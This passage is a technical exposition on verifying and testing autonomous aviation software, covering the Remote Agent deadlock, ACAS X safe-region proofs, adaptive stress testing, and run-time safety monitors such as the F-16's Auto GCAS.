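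They found five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. The error that broke the first property let the daemon interrupt a task just before the task released a lock. The task then ended with the lock still in place.

Another error let the daemon sleep through a failure. The daemon would check the table for new events and, if it found none, go to sleep. If a condition failed between the check and the sleep, the wake-up signal came too early to have any effect. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the check and the sleep in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that nothing can interrupt.

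Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, spread over six calendar weeks, and checking it took about one week more. A typical run covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less. The Executive's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors any other way.

### Deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took over the probe at 11:04 am Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999. By 7 am on Tuesday, it was clear that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as planned. Two of the Executive's threads, which are parts that run side by side, were in *deadlock*, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The probe was healthy, and the team ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives met.

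The cause was the same kind of error as the daemon's. A thread had checked for new events, found none and gone to sleep, but an event had arrived between the check and the sleep. The faulty code was in a different part of the Executive, written after the 1997 check ended. That check had been a trial of the method, and the group was not assigned to check the rest of the program and lacked the resources to do so.

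More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced the deadlock. Nayak and colleagues write that the wrong thread never won the race in thousands of attempts on the ground. Even thousands of attempts can miss a rare event. If the wrong thread won one race in 10,000, there would still be a 74% chance that it won none of 3,000. Thread timing also depends on the computer and what else it is running, so the odds in flight may have been different. A model checker avoids both problems because it tries every order of events, however unlikely.

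After the flight, the Ames group tried to find the error without help from the flight team. On a Friday, some of them began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others, who did not know where the suspected error was, modelled those lines in Java. By Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. The trial wasn't completely blind, because the group knew that something had gone wrong in communication between the planner and the Executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

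The flight team had found the error and written a repair by Tuesday afternoon. Mission managers decided not to send it because it had received too little testing and the deadlock seemed unlikely to recur. A six-hour run on Friday met the remaining objectives.

The deadlock came from a coordination error, not a wrong objective. Both threads were working towards the same plan, and changing either one's goal would not have prevented it. The case is evidence that model checking can find faults in the mechanisms that keep agents from interfering with each other, but not that it can find an objective that conflicts with the mission.

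### Checking an agent's choices

A deadlock is a fault whatever the program is for, so a model checker can look for one without information about the agent's goals. Checking whether an agent makes good decisions requires that information. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and others have developed a way to check the decisions of agents whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A *belief* here is an entry in the agent's store of information, and it may be wrong.

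Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, contrast two properties:

□ ¬bad  and  □ B ¬bad.

The symbol □ means "at all times", ¬ means "not", and B means "the agent believes". The first property is that nothing bad ever happens, which nobody can prove without a model of the outside world. The second concerns only the agent. In practice, the researchers check whether the agent ever chooses an action it believes to be wrong. They leave out the physics and let the checker supply every combination of the inputs they have listed.

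They applied this to a team of satellites in low orbit. A lead agent assigns four satellites to places in a line or a square, and each satellite flies to its place and reports back. If a thruster's fuel line breaks, the satellite can switch to a spare. The researchers proved that the leader never believes it has given one satellite two places, or two satellites the same place, and that a satellite reports being in position only if it believes it is.

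The proofs fit together as contracts, with one proof establishing what another assumes. One shows that the leader eventually believes the line has formed, assuming every satellite it instructs reports being in place. Another shows that each satellite will send that report, assuming its navigation software produces a plan and following the plan works. Showing that the plan works requires a separate analysis of the thrusters and the control software. Dennis and colleagues left thruster failures, corrupted messages and hostile agents out of their analysis of the whole team.

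The researchers had already tested the program in simulation and on a physical test rig, where they could push the satellites off course by hand. Model checking still uncovered gaps. For example, the agent had no suitable plan if a thruster reported a new fault after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. They added plans for these cases.

This kind of check separates bad choices from bad information, which is useful when examining the accidents described earlier. The autothrottle at Amsterdam would pass, because the fault was in its height reading. But the automatic thrust restoration (ATR) on the Stockholm flight would pass too, because the check tests an agent's choices only against beliefs it can hold, and the ATR's designers gave it no way to represent a surge.

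Webster's team applied the method to an unmanned aircraft, using the rules that human pilots follow. According to Sogokon and colleagues, the British Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and the team formalised three passages. Under these passages, two aircraft that meet head-on must each turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise, and an aircraft must not taxi without permission.

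The first two rules, read literally, conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. A human pilot would simply turn right, but a program needs to be told which rule takes priority. One solution is to limit the left-turn rule to turns made for navigation. Formalising the rules exposed this unresolved conflict before any aircraft encountered it.

### A pilot and a software copilot

Contracts can also cover people, such as pilots. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software copilot for an air taxi, tested in a flight simulator. Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable, so the copilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser sensor and an inertial unit. If one sensor's reading differs from the others, the copilot warns the pilot and recommends another sensor, but the pilot makes the final decision.

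The model includes "requirements" for the pilot, such as responding to every warning about a sensor. Given these and the copilot's requirements, the researchers proved nine properties of the team. One is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot rejected the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier. This proves that the pair follow their rule on priority, but not that the aircraft's estimate of its position is correct, because the pilot may be wrong.

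The researchers then translated the copilot's program for a second model checker and ran 50 queries on it. They found nine errors through this work and the simulations. Two were in the translation software, and the other seven were as follows.

| Location | Error |
|---|---|
| Copilot's program | Missed the pilot's answer to a sensor warning |
| Copilot's program | Missed the pilot's choice of landing site after an aborted landing |
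| Copilot's program | Recommended a sensor without checking that it was reliable |
| Copilot's program | Had no rule for a throttle setting of exactly 0.9, which let the throttle exceed its maximum |
| Copilot's program | Never cleared the order to abort a landing |
| Copilot's requirements | Misplaced parentheses in the rule for recommending a sensor |
| Pilot's "requirements" | Chose a landing site one time step too late |

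The unchecked recommendation is the most worrying for the team, because a pilot who trusted the copilot could have switched from one bad sensor to another. The copilot's contract required the check, and the proof about the team relied on that contract, but the program didn't perform the check. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had developed the contract and the program in parallel, and they noticed the mismatch only when they compared the two.

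The assumption about the pilot is even weaker, because the model leaves out pilots who answer late or not at all. The researchers left that case for later work. Boeing made a similar assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS on the 737 MAX. A written contract lets a reviewer find the assumption and ask what happens if it fails.

### What ACAS X optimises

ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, has two conflicting aims. It should prevent near collisions, which its designers define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It should also avoid needless alerts, which disturb pilots and may make them stop trusting the system.

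ACAS X's designers combined the aims of preventing collisions and limiting alerts in one score, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for an alert. They modelled an encounter as a series of steps in which each aircraft may climb, descend or turn with certain probabilities. A computer calculated the expected score of every possible instruction in every listed situation and stored the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the situation, interpolates between the nearest entries, and normally gives the instruction with the best score.

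In a simplified version with a single decision, let a near collision cost C and an alert cost c. If the chance of a near collision is p₀ without an alert and p₁ with one, an alert is worthwhile when

p₀ − p₁ > c ÷ C.

If the penalty for a near collision is 10,000 times the penalty for an alert, the system stays silent unless an alert would lower the probability of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000. It is therefore designed to stay silent in some cases where the risk is small. The real table also accounts for later steps, so the system can wait a second and alert then.

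### Proving where an instruction is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the *safe region* for each instruction, which is the set of situations in which a pilot who follows the instruction will avoid a near collision. They did not try to prove that ACAS X prevents every near collision. No system could, since two aircraft may already be too close to get out of each other's way.

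Suppose an aircraft in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, while another approaches head-on at the same height. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. At a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches its climb rate in 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. After t seconds it has gained at least 25t − 39 feet, so it takes 5.6 seconds to gain the required 100 feet. If the aircraft are closing at 1,000 feet per second, they must start about 6,100 feet apart, because the climbing aircraft must have gained the 100 feet by the time they are within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the distance rises to about 11,100 feet.

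The researchers derived general formulas of this kind and proved them correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera. They then compared the safe regions with the ACAS X table at all 648,591,384,375 of its points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, ACAS X gave a safe instruction at 97.7% of the points or had none available to give. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, ACAS X gave an instruction outside its safe region although a safe one existed.

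In one of these cases, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. Without intervention, they would cross altitudes early and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically as they passed. ACAS X instructs the first aircraft not to climb. It levels off, the other keeps descending, and they pass with 67 feet between them. The researchers traced this mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the ACAS X team began improving that estimate.

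Most of the 15 billion points were less alarming. The first analysis assumed that the pilot would follow one instruction forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an instruction later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore also accepted any instruction that a second one could still make safe. This reduced the number of problem points to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to respond. Not all of these are dangerous, because the formulas are conservative. Engineers also tested the full system on encounters based on many of the original problem points, and it resolved many of them with a later instruction.

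At the problem points, the individual objective in the table conflicts with the system's safety limit. Some of these points come from mistakes, such as the bad timing estimate, and others may come from the deliberate trade-off to limit needless alerts. Jeannin and colleagues discussed three remedies with the ACAS X team. Designers could give unsafe instructions a prohibitive penalty when they compute the table, adjust the scores in flight, or check the final instruction and replace it if it lies outside the safe region. The last remedy keeps the limit out of the score, as Curran and colleagues did with sector capacity.

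The proofs assume that ACAS X has perfect information about both aircraft, that neither turns, and that the other aircraft never changes its speed or rate of climb. They therefore don't cover an intruder with its own collision avoidance system, as in the Überlingen collision. The comparison also covers only the points listed in the table, while ACAS X interpolates between them, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

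### When both aircraft can manoeuvre

*Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) drops the assumption that the intruder is passive. Two pilots who both want to avoid a collision may still choose incompatible maneuvers, so the paper models the encounter as a *hybrid game*, which combines discrete choices with continuous motion and lets different players make the choices. The proof must show that one aircraft has a safe response to whatever the other does within stated limits. This is much closer to the problem of two agents with separate objectives, though the result still depends on both aircraft staying within those limits.

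When a design changes, its proof also has to be updated. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) addresses this for models that combine software and physical motion, with ACAS X as one example. The ACAS X safe region has two equivalent descriptions. One refers to every future moment and is easier to use in a proof. The other is plain arithmetic and is easier to compare with a table. The original safety theorem used the first description, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* transfers the theorem to the second without repeating the whole proof. This makes the proof easier to maintain, but it still relies on the same assumptions about the aircraft.

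### What a proof leaves out

Every check above began with abstraction, to make the model small enough to examine. The Ames group chose its abstractions by judgment in 1997 and did not prove that the model preserved every error in the program. All the errors they found were real, but the model could have left out others. Mistakes in a model can also make a check meaningless. In the air taxi study, one variable with the wrong type made properties pass when they should have failed. The researchers caught the mistake because they had included properties they expected to fail.

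Scale is the second limit. Ten yes-or-no inputs can arrive in 1,024 combinations each time an agent looks for new information, and the combinations multiply with each step. When Dennis and colleagues checked a single satellite without thruster failures, the check took 10 seconds and covered 33 states. Allowing any of three thrusters to fail raised this to more than an hour and 16,609 states. When they tried to prove the stronger property that the satellite would recover from a fault and reach its place, they had to limit the faults to one thruster. Contracts help by keeping each check small, but someone must then make sure that every assumption holds.

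Learned components are harder to verify because they contain no readable rules. Engineers have compressed a version of the ACAS X table for drones about a thousandfold by training neural networks to imitate it. A safe region is still useful because it applies however the system arrived at its instruction. Verification tools can search a network for inputs that produce instructions outside the region, and have found thousands of them in one experimental network. Proofs of safety for such networks also exist, under favourable assumptions such as perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. A controller that keeps learning in service could invalidate its own proof. Leahy and colleagues suggest such a system might update its own verification, but someone would then have to verify the part that does the updating.

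The last limit, that somebody has to write down the system property first, matters most for misalignment. The clearest successes here concern two properties that are easy to state: threads don't deadlock, and aircraft don't come too close. Before 1991, the natural property to check for automatic thrust restoration would have been that it restores thrust when an engine fails. A model checker could have confirmed this for every combination of normal and failed engines, and the function would still have pushed surging engines to destruction. Some requirements can't yet be written in formal notation at all. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of rules that depend on what a pilot of a certain skill could do.

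## Automated search for rare failures

Engineers who cannot prove that a design is safe can still run its actual software in a simulator and look for failures. Random runs seldom reveal the failures that matter in a well-designed system, because engineers have usually fixed any failure common enough to show up in them. The remaining failures tend to require several unlikely events in the right order. Remote Agent's deadlock occurred only if a signal arrived between a check and a sleep, and 300 hours of ground tests never produced it.

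### How many runs a one-in-a-million failure needs

Suppose each run has a probability p = 10⁻⁶ of ending in a failure. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

After a million runs this is only 63%. Raising it to 95% takes about three million.

Measuring how often the failure happens takes many more runs. If each run fails with probability p, n runs produce np failures on average, and the relative error in the estimated rate is about 1 ÷ √(np). An error of 10% requires 100 failures, which takes 100 million runs if one run in a million fails. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a general rule of 10ʳ⁺² runs for a probability of 10⁻ʳ. At one second per run, 100 million runs would take a single processor more than three years.

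Studies of learned flight controllers are usually much smaller. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests controllers on aircraft with stuck or fluttering control surfaces, using 1,000 runs per set. That is enough to compare the study's measure, how far the aircraft stray from their paths on average. But 1,000 runs have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

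Collisions between airliners are rarer still. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours. Engineers therefore start each simulation with aircraft already approaching each other, rather than simulating ordinary flights. They use an *encounter model*, which describes statistically how aircraft behave when they are close together. Even then, measuring a one-in-a-billion chance of a near mid-air collision takes billions of simulated encounters.

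*Importance sampling* reduces the number of simulator runs needed to estimate how probable a failure is. Engineers make dangerous disturbances more common than they are in reality, then give each failure less weight to compensate. If they make a certain gust ten times as frequent, a failure that involves it counts as a tenth of a failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) tests a refinement of this method on a simulated system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. To repair a design, engineers need to know how a failure happens as well as how probable it is.

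### A search rewarded for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* finds rare failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. The system under test runs in a simulator, where a learning program controls the *disturbances*, the random parts of the surroundings such as wind, sensor noise or the pilots' actions. The program searches for the most likely events that would make the system fail.

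The likelihood of a failure matters because almost any vehicle can fail if its surroundings are dangerous enough. An oncoming car can always swerve into its path at the last moment, and a list of such crashes would not help a designer much.

Let s be the state of the simulation, x the disturbance at one time step, and p(x | s) its probability in that state. In Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the reward is

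- R_E if the run ends in a failure,
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance,
- log p(x | s) at every step before the end.

A run that ends in failure therefore earns R_E plus the sum of the logarithms. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure earns the highest reward. With natural logarithms, a failure that needs two 1-in-10 events adds 2 × log 0.1 = −4.6 to R_E, while one that needs a single 1-in-1,000 event adds −6.9. R_E has to be large enough that the program doesn't favor a likely run without a failure.

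The first version of the reward gave minus infinity to every run without a failure. A miss by 200 feet scored the same as a miss by two miles, so the search was little better than random until it found a failure. Adding the miss distance to the reward lets the program build up a failure one step at a time. Suppose a failure needs five events in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 16. Random runs produce all five about once in a million attempts. A program that could detect progress after each event would need about 16 attempts per event, or 80 in total. Real searches get a much less clear signal, but they save runs in the same way.

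The search does not need access to the inside of the software. Simulators draw their random events from a *seed*, a number that fixes what a random number generator produces. The program chooses one seed per time step, and it can return to any earlier point by restarting the simulator and replaying the same seeds. It uses a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which keeps a branching record of the sequences it has tried:

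1. Start a run from the encounter's initial state.
2. At a point that earlier runs have visited N times, try a new random seed if fewer than kN^α seeds have been tried there. Otherwise, reuse the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N ÷ n), where Q is the average reward after that seed and n is how often the program has used it.
3. On reaching a point that no earlier run has visited, add it to the record and finish the run with random seeds.
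4. Add up the rewards and update Q for every seed chosen from the record.
5. Repeat, and keep the run with the highest total reward.

The square root in the second step favours seeds the program has rarely used, so it doesn't drop them too early. With the settings for two aircraft (k = 0.5, α = 0.85 and 2,000 runs), the program tries about 320 different seeds for the first second of an encounter and uses the rest of its runs to follow up the better ones.

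### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. The FAA supplied the software in compiled form, so they could run it but not read it. Every aircraft in the simulator carried the system. Pilots flew as the encounter model predicted until they received an instruction. They obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds and any later one after three. The sensors had no noise. The search therefore controlled only the pilots' turns and speed throughout, and the rest of their flying when they were not carrying out an instruction.

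The search found 18 near mid-air collisions in 100 encounters between two aircraft, and 25 in 100 encounters between three. Lee and colleagues also ran random simulations of two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time and found none. The search program was steering each encounter towards a collision, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand and found several patterns:

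| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Crossing during the delay | The aircraft cross in altitude after ACAS X issues an instruction but before the pilot responds, so one starts to climb from below the other |
| Fast turns | A turn shortens the time to closest approach, which ACAS X has to estimate |
| Manoeuvring against the instruction | A pilot accelerates the wrong way during the delay, then obeys |
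| Sudden manoeuvre | Two level aircraft are about to pass safely when one climbs or dives towards the other |
| No room | One of three aircraft has another below it and a third descending from above |
| Conflicting coordination | All three aircraft receive contradictory messages and hold the same vertical rate |

Most failures had several causes. In one, a pilot changed altitude twice before the first instruction, the aircraft turned towards each other, and they then crossed in altitude during the delay. ACAS X reversed its instruction too late.

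Lee and colleagues judged most of these encounters very unlikely in practice. The simulator also left out the traffic warnings that ACAS X gives before an instruction. Those warnings would make a sudden manoeuvre towards another aircraft less likely. Designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in such cases, but pilots would then receive more needless alerts.

The conflicting-coordination failure is different because no pilot does anything strange. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each pair agrees which aircraft will pass above the other. Suppose A is to pass above B, B above C, and A above C. B receives one message to go up and another to go down, so it stays level while A passes above it and C below. But if C is to pass above A instead, all three receive contradictory messages. Two of the eight possible combinations of choices are circular in this way, but ACAS X does not choose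 at random, so this fraction is not an estimate of how often they occur. The developers of both TCAS and ACAS X already knew about the problem and were working on it, so the search had rediscovered a real fault.

### Where one system fails and the other does not

Regulators deciding whether to replace TCAS also needed to know whether ACAS X would fail in encounters that TCAS handled well. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran two simulators on the same seeds, one with each system. Let e be 1 if a near mid-air collision occurs and 0 if not, with subscript 1 for the ACAS X simulator and 2 for the TCAS simulator. The total reward is

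[R_E e₁ − d₁(1 − e₁)] − [R_E e₂ − d₂(1 − e₂)] + Σ(log p₁ + log p₂).

The program scores highest when the ACAS X aircraft nearly collide, the TCAS aircraft stay far apart, and both runs are likely. Lee and colleagues also had to add a strong penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against an instruction. The ACAS X team already knew about those failures and wanted to see others, but the original reward didn't reflect that.

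The researchers searched 2,700 encounters, taking three hours on one processor for each, and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. They later swapped the two systems and repeated the search.

| Search | Runs kept | Near mid-air collisions | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

In one encounter where only ACAS X failed, each aircraft was moving toward the other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second. They closed by at least 700 feet during the pilots' five-second delay and crossed in altitude before they could level off. ACAS X then strengthened its instructions in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. Under TCAS, which gave no instruction, the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues relate such cases to ACAS X's tendency to alert late.

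TCAS failed differently. Two aircraft met almost head-on at the same height, and TCAS gave its instructions just as they crossed in altitude, so obeying brought them closer. It reversed the instructions, but the pilots' delay let the aircraft cross again, and they nearly collided on the third crossing. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not change them.

The counts favour ACAS X but are weak evidence of its overall safety, since several of the runs come from the same encounter. Random simulation is a better way to estimate overall safety. In nearly six million random encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X. The differential search adds examples of encounters in which an airline could be worse off with ACAS X than with TCAS.

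### Reading the failures as misalignment

Lee and colleagues write about failures, not misalignment, so this is an interpretation of their results. In their search, a failure means that the system has not met its objective of keeping aircraft apart. The agents in the simulator have other objectives. Pilots follow their intended routes until they receive an instruction, and ACAS X balances preventing collisions against avoiding needless alerts. In every failure the search finds, the software and the simulated pilots do what their designers specified, but the aircraft still fail to stay apart.

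That alone doesn't make a failure misalignment. An aircraft trapped between two others may have had no safe option, and then a better objective would not have helped. If ACAS X fails in an encounter where TCAS keeps the aircraft apart, a safe set of instructions probably existed. The comparison is not exact, because the simulated pilots may fly differently once the two systems have given different instructions.

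The late alerts come closest to a conflict of objectives. ACAS X waits because its score penalises alerts, and in a few encounters waiting leaves too little time. Failures in fast turns result more from missing information, because ACAS X has to estimate how the other aircraft is moving. The circular coordination among three aircraft is an *unsettled conflict*, because each pair has made a sound agreement but no rule reconciles all three.

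An engineer could also search directly for misalignment by defining a failure as a case where changing one agent's action raises that agent's score but lowers the global reward G. Factoredness is an average over many states, while this search would look for likely states where such failures occur. Like difference rewards, it would need a second run for each comparison. It would also need access to each agent's score.

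### Newer targets

Researchers have extended adaptive stress testing from collision avoidance to other flight software. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it on part of a commercial flight management system that GE was developing, to look for inconsistencies in the routes the system predicted. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applied the method to the version of ACAS X for small drones, using a neural network to guide the search.

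NASA now distributes an open-source version called AdaStress. Brat's *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* reports that GE has built it into its own testing tools and that General Atomics, a drone manufacturer, also uses it. Agogino's *AI Verification Tools* says that AdaStress works on large neural networks and can find previously unknown failure conditions. Both sources are summary slides from the laboratory that makes the tool, and they give no counts of failures, so they are better evidence of adoption than of performance.

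Other search methods examine whole teams of drones. Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016), in *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution*, looked for encounters between drones that were likely to happen and would reveal faults. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) found cases in which disturbing one drone's position signal indirectly caused collisions in the swarm, and found them more often in larger swarms. In these cases the first fault is *wrong information*, but the harm spreads because the drones respond to one another, so testing each drone alone would miss it.

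Automated search would also suit the rival delivery fleets that Sharifi and colleagues trained. It could already show which of their failures are most likely. Random simulation is enough to find failures for now, because a few hundred runs usually include a near collision, but search would become necessary once the policies improved.

In the strongest recent test of adaptive stress testing on a finished product, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied the method to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where random simulation found none. A newer method, which uses a diffusion model to generate disturbances, found more likely and more varied failures but took more computing. Variety matters because once adaptive stress testing finds a failure, it searches only for more likely versions of that failure and may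 miss other kinds.

### What the search cannot reach

The search can only use disturbances that someone has put in the simulator. In the ACAS X study, every simulated pilot obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay, so no sequence of seeds could have reproduced the Überlingen collision, in which one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. The simulated sensors were noiseless, so the search also could not have found a failure like the one at Amsterdam, where an altimeter gave a false height. Someone could add disobedient pilots or faulty sensors, but they would have to think of them and estimate how likely they are.

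Those estimates also determine which failures the search reports first. The encounter model for ACAS X came from radar records of American airspace. Katz and colleagues note that new kinds of aircraft may have too little data, so engineers have to rely on expert judgment. If the engineers underestimate the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre by a factor of a thousand, the search may report a less important failure instead.

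A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near mid-air collision, and Lee and colleagues could not determine whether none was possible or the search had missed it. The search found more near mid-air collisions when they gave it more computing time, so some of those 82 encounters may well contain one.

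## Flight tests and in-flight safety monitors

A search before flight can miss some failures, so engineers often add *run-time assurance*, a monitor that corrects dangerous commands in flight. The monitor is simple enough to verify. It uses only the vehicle's state and the agent's command, so it can check commands from a human pilot, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network whose workings nobody fully understands.

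### How a monitor steps in

Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, place the monitor between the agent and the controls, where it repeats a short cycle:

1. Read the vehicle's state and the agent's command.
2. Predict whether the command would take the vehicle out of its *safe set*.
3. If not, pass the command on unchanged. If so, send a safer command instead.
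4. Return control once the agent's own commands are safe again.

The safe set must exclude some states in which the vehicle has not yet broken any limit. An aircraft diving steeply 50 feet above the ground has not hit anything, but no command can save it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues therefore count a state as safe only if some available command can still keep the vehicle within its limits.

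Monitors find the safer command in one of two ways. A *switching* monitor hands the vehicle to a backup controller, which might level the wings and climb. An *optimising* monitor makes the smallest correction that works. It looks for the command u closest to the agent's command, u_des, that satisfies a *barrier condition*:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖²  subject to  dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The safety margin h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

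Suppose an aircraft must stay at least 100 feet above flat ground, and its agent controls the vertical speed u directly. If z is the height, then h = z − 100 and dh/dt = u. With α(h) = 0.1h, the condition becomes

u ≥ −0.1(z − 100).

The agent commands a descent of 30 feet per second. At 600 feet the condition allows 50 feet per second, so the monitor leaves the command unchanged. Below 400 feet the monitor begins to correct it, allowing only 10 feet per second at 200 feet and no descent at 100 feet.

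Real aircraft need time to change direction. If one is descending at 300 feet per second, takes a second to roll upright and then accelerates upwards at four times gravity, it loses about 650 feet before it stops descending. A monitor has to predict the whole recovery, because the aircraft's current height alone does not show whether it is safe.

The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. If the altimeter in the example reads 200 feet too high, the monitor will still allow a descent of 10 feet per second as the aircraft reaches the ground.

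### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented monitor in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighters. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor called "recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds left, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a 5-g climb, and the aircraft then levelled off.

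Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it flies the recovery and then returns control. Its designers ranked three requirements:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
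2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

Avoiding the ground, the system's purpose, ranks last because fighter pilots often fly towards the ground deliberately. A monitor that put it first would keep pulling them out of attacks. With this ranking, the monitor has to wait until the pilot has almost no time left to recover. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise gives preventing nuisance warnings priority over recovering the aircraft. In its first save, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

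The ranking settles most of the conflict between monitor and pilot before flight. Nobody had done this adequately for MCAS on the 737 MAX. Mark Skoog, who led autonomy research at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, has described the system as briefly locking the pilot out during a recovery, but Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives the Air Force once predicted the system would save over the F-16 fleet's remaining service life. The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but this figure describes the system's capability rather than its service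 record.

In 103 test flights before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence.

There is less evidence on unwanted activations. Edwards Air Force Base reports that engineers adjusted the predictions, recoveries and altitude margins after 2010 to increase protection and reduce unwanted activations. Neither that account nor the two counts of saves includes how often the system has taken over needlessly in service. The public record is therefore good evidence that Auto GCAS prevents collisions, but not that it avoids interrupting pilots unnecessarily.

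### When two monitors disagree

Several monitors on one aircraft can create a new conflict, because a ground monitor may command a turn towards another aircraft while a traffic monitor commands a manoeuvre to avoid it. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Skoog calls this a "force fight", the term a flight director used for the conflict between Nauka and the space station.

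NASA Armstrong's *expandable variable autonomy architecture* gives each hazard its own monitor, because Skoog thinks a single monitor for every hazard would be as hard to certify as an artificial intelligence. Each monitor estimates the consequence of not getting control. A component called the "moral compass" gives control to the monitor with the worst predicted consequence.

The weights come from a separate set of rules, which a regulator or local authority can supply. A delivery aircraft might use one set over open country and another, with noise limits, over a city. Keeping the rules separate lets people inspect the priorities without reading the flight software.

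This method settles which monitor has control, but that monitor's manoeuvre can still cause the accident the other was designed to prevent. For example, the ground monitor could avoid terrain by turning into the other aircraft. An optimising monitor can do better by searching for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards and using the ranking only when none exists. Skoog gave the interview before the planned flight tests, so it describes the design, not test results.

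### Safe but in the way

A monitor chooses actions to meet an objective, so it is an agent, and its objective can conflict with the mission. It can protect a limit very reliably by keeping the vehicle far from that limit.

In the example of the 100-foot floor, α determines how tightly the monitor limits the descent rate. Descending from 5,100 to 200 feet at the fastest permitted rate takes 39 seconds with α(h) = 0.1h and more than three minutes with α(h) = 0.02h. Both monitors keep the aircraft above the floor, but the second could ruin a mission that needs a quick descent.

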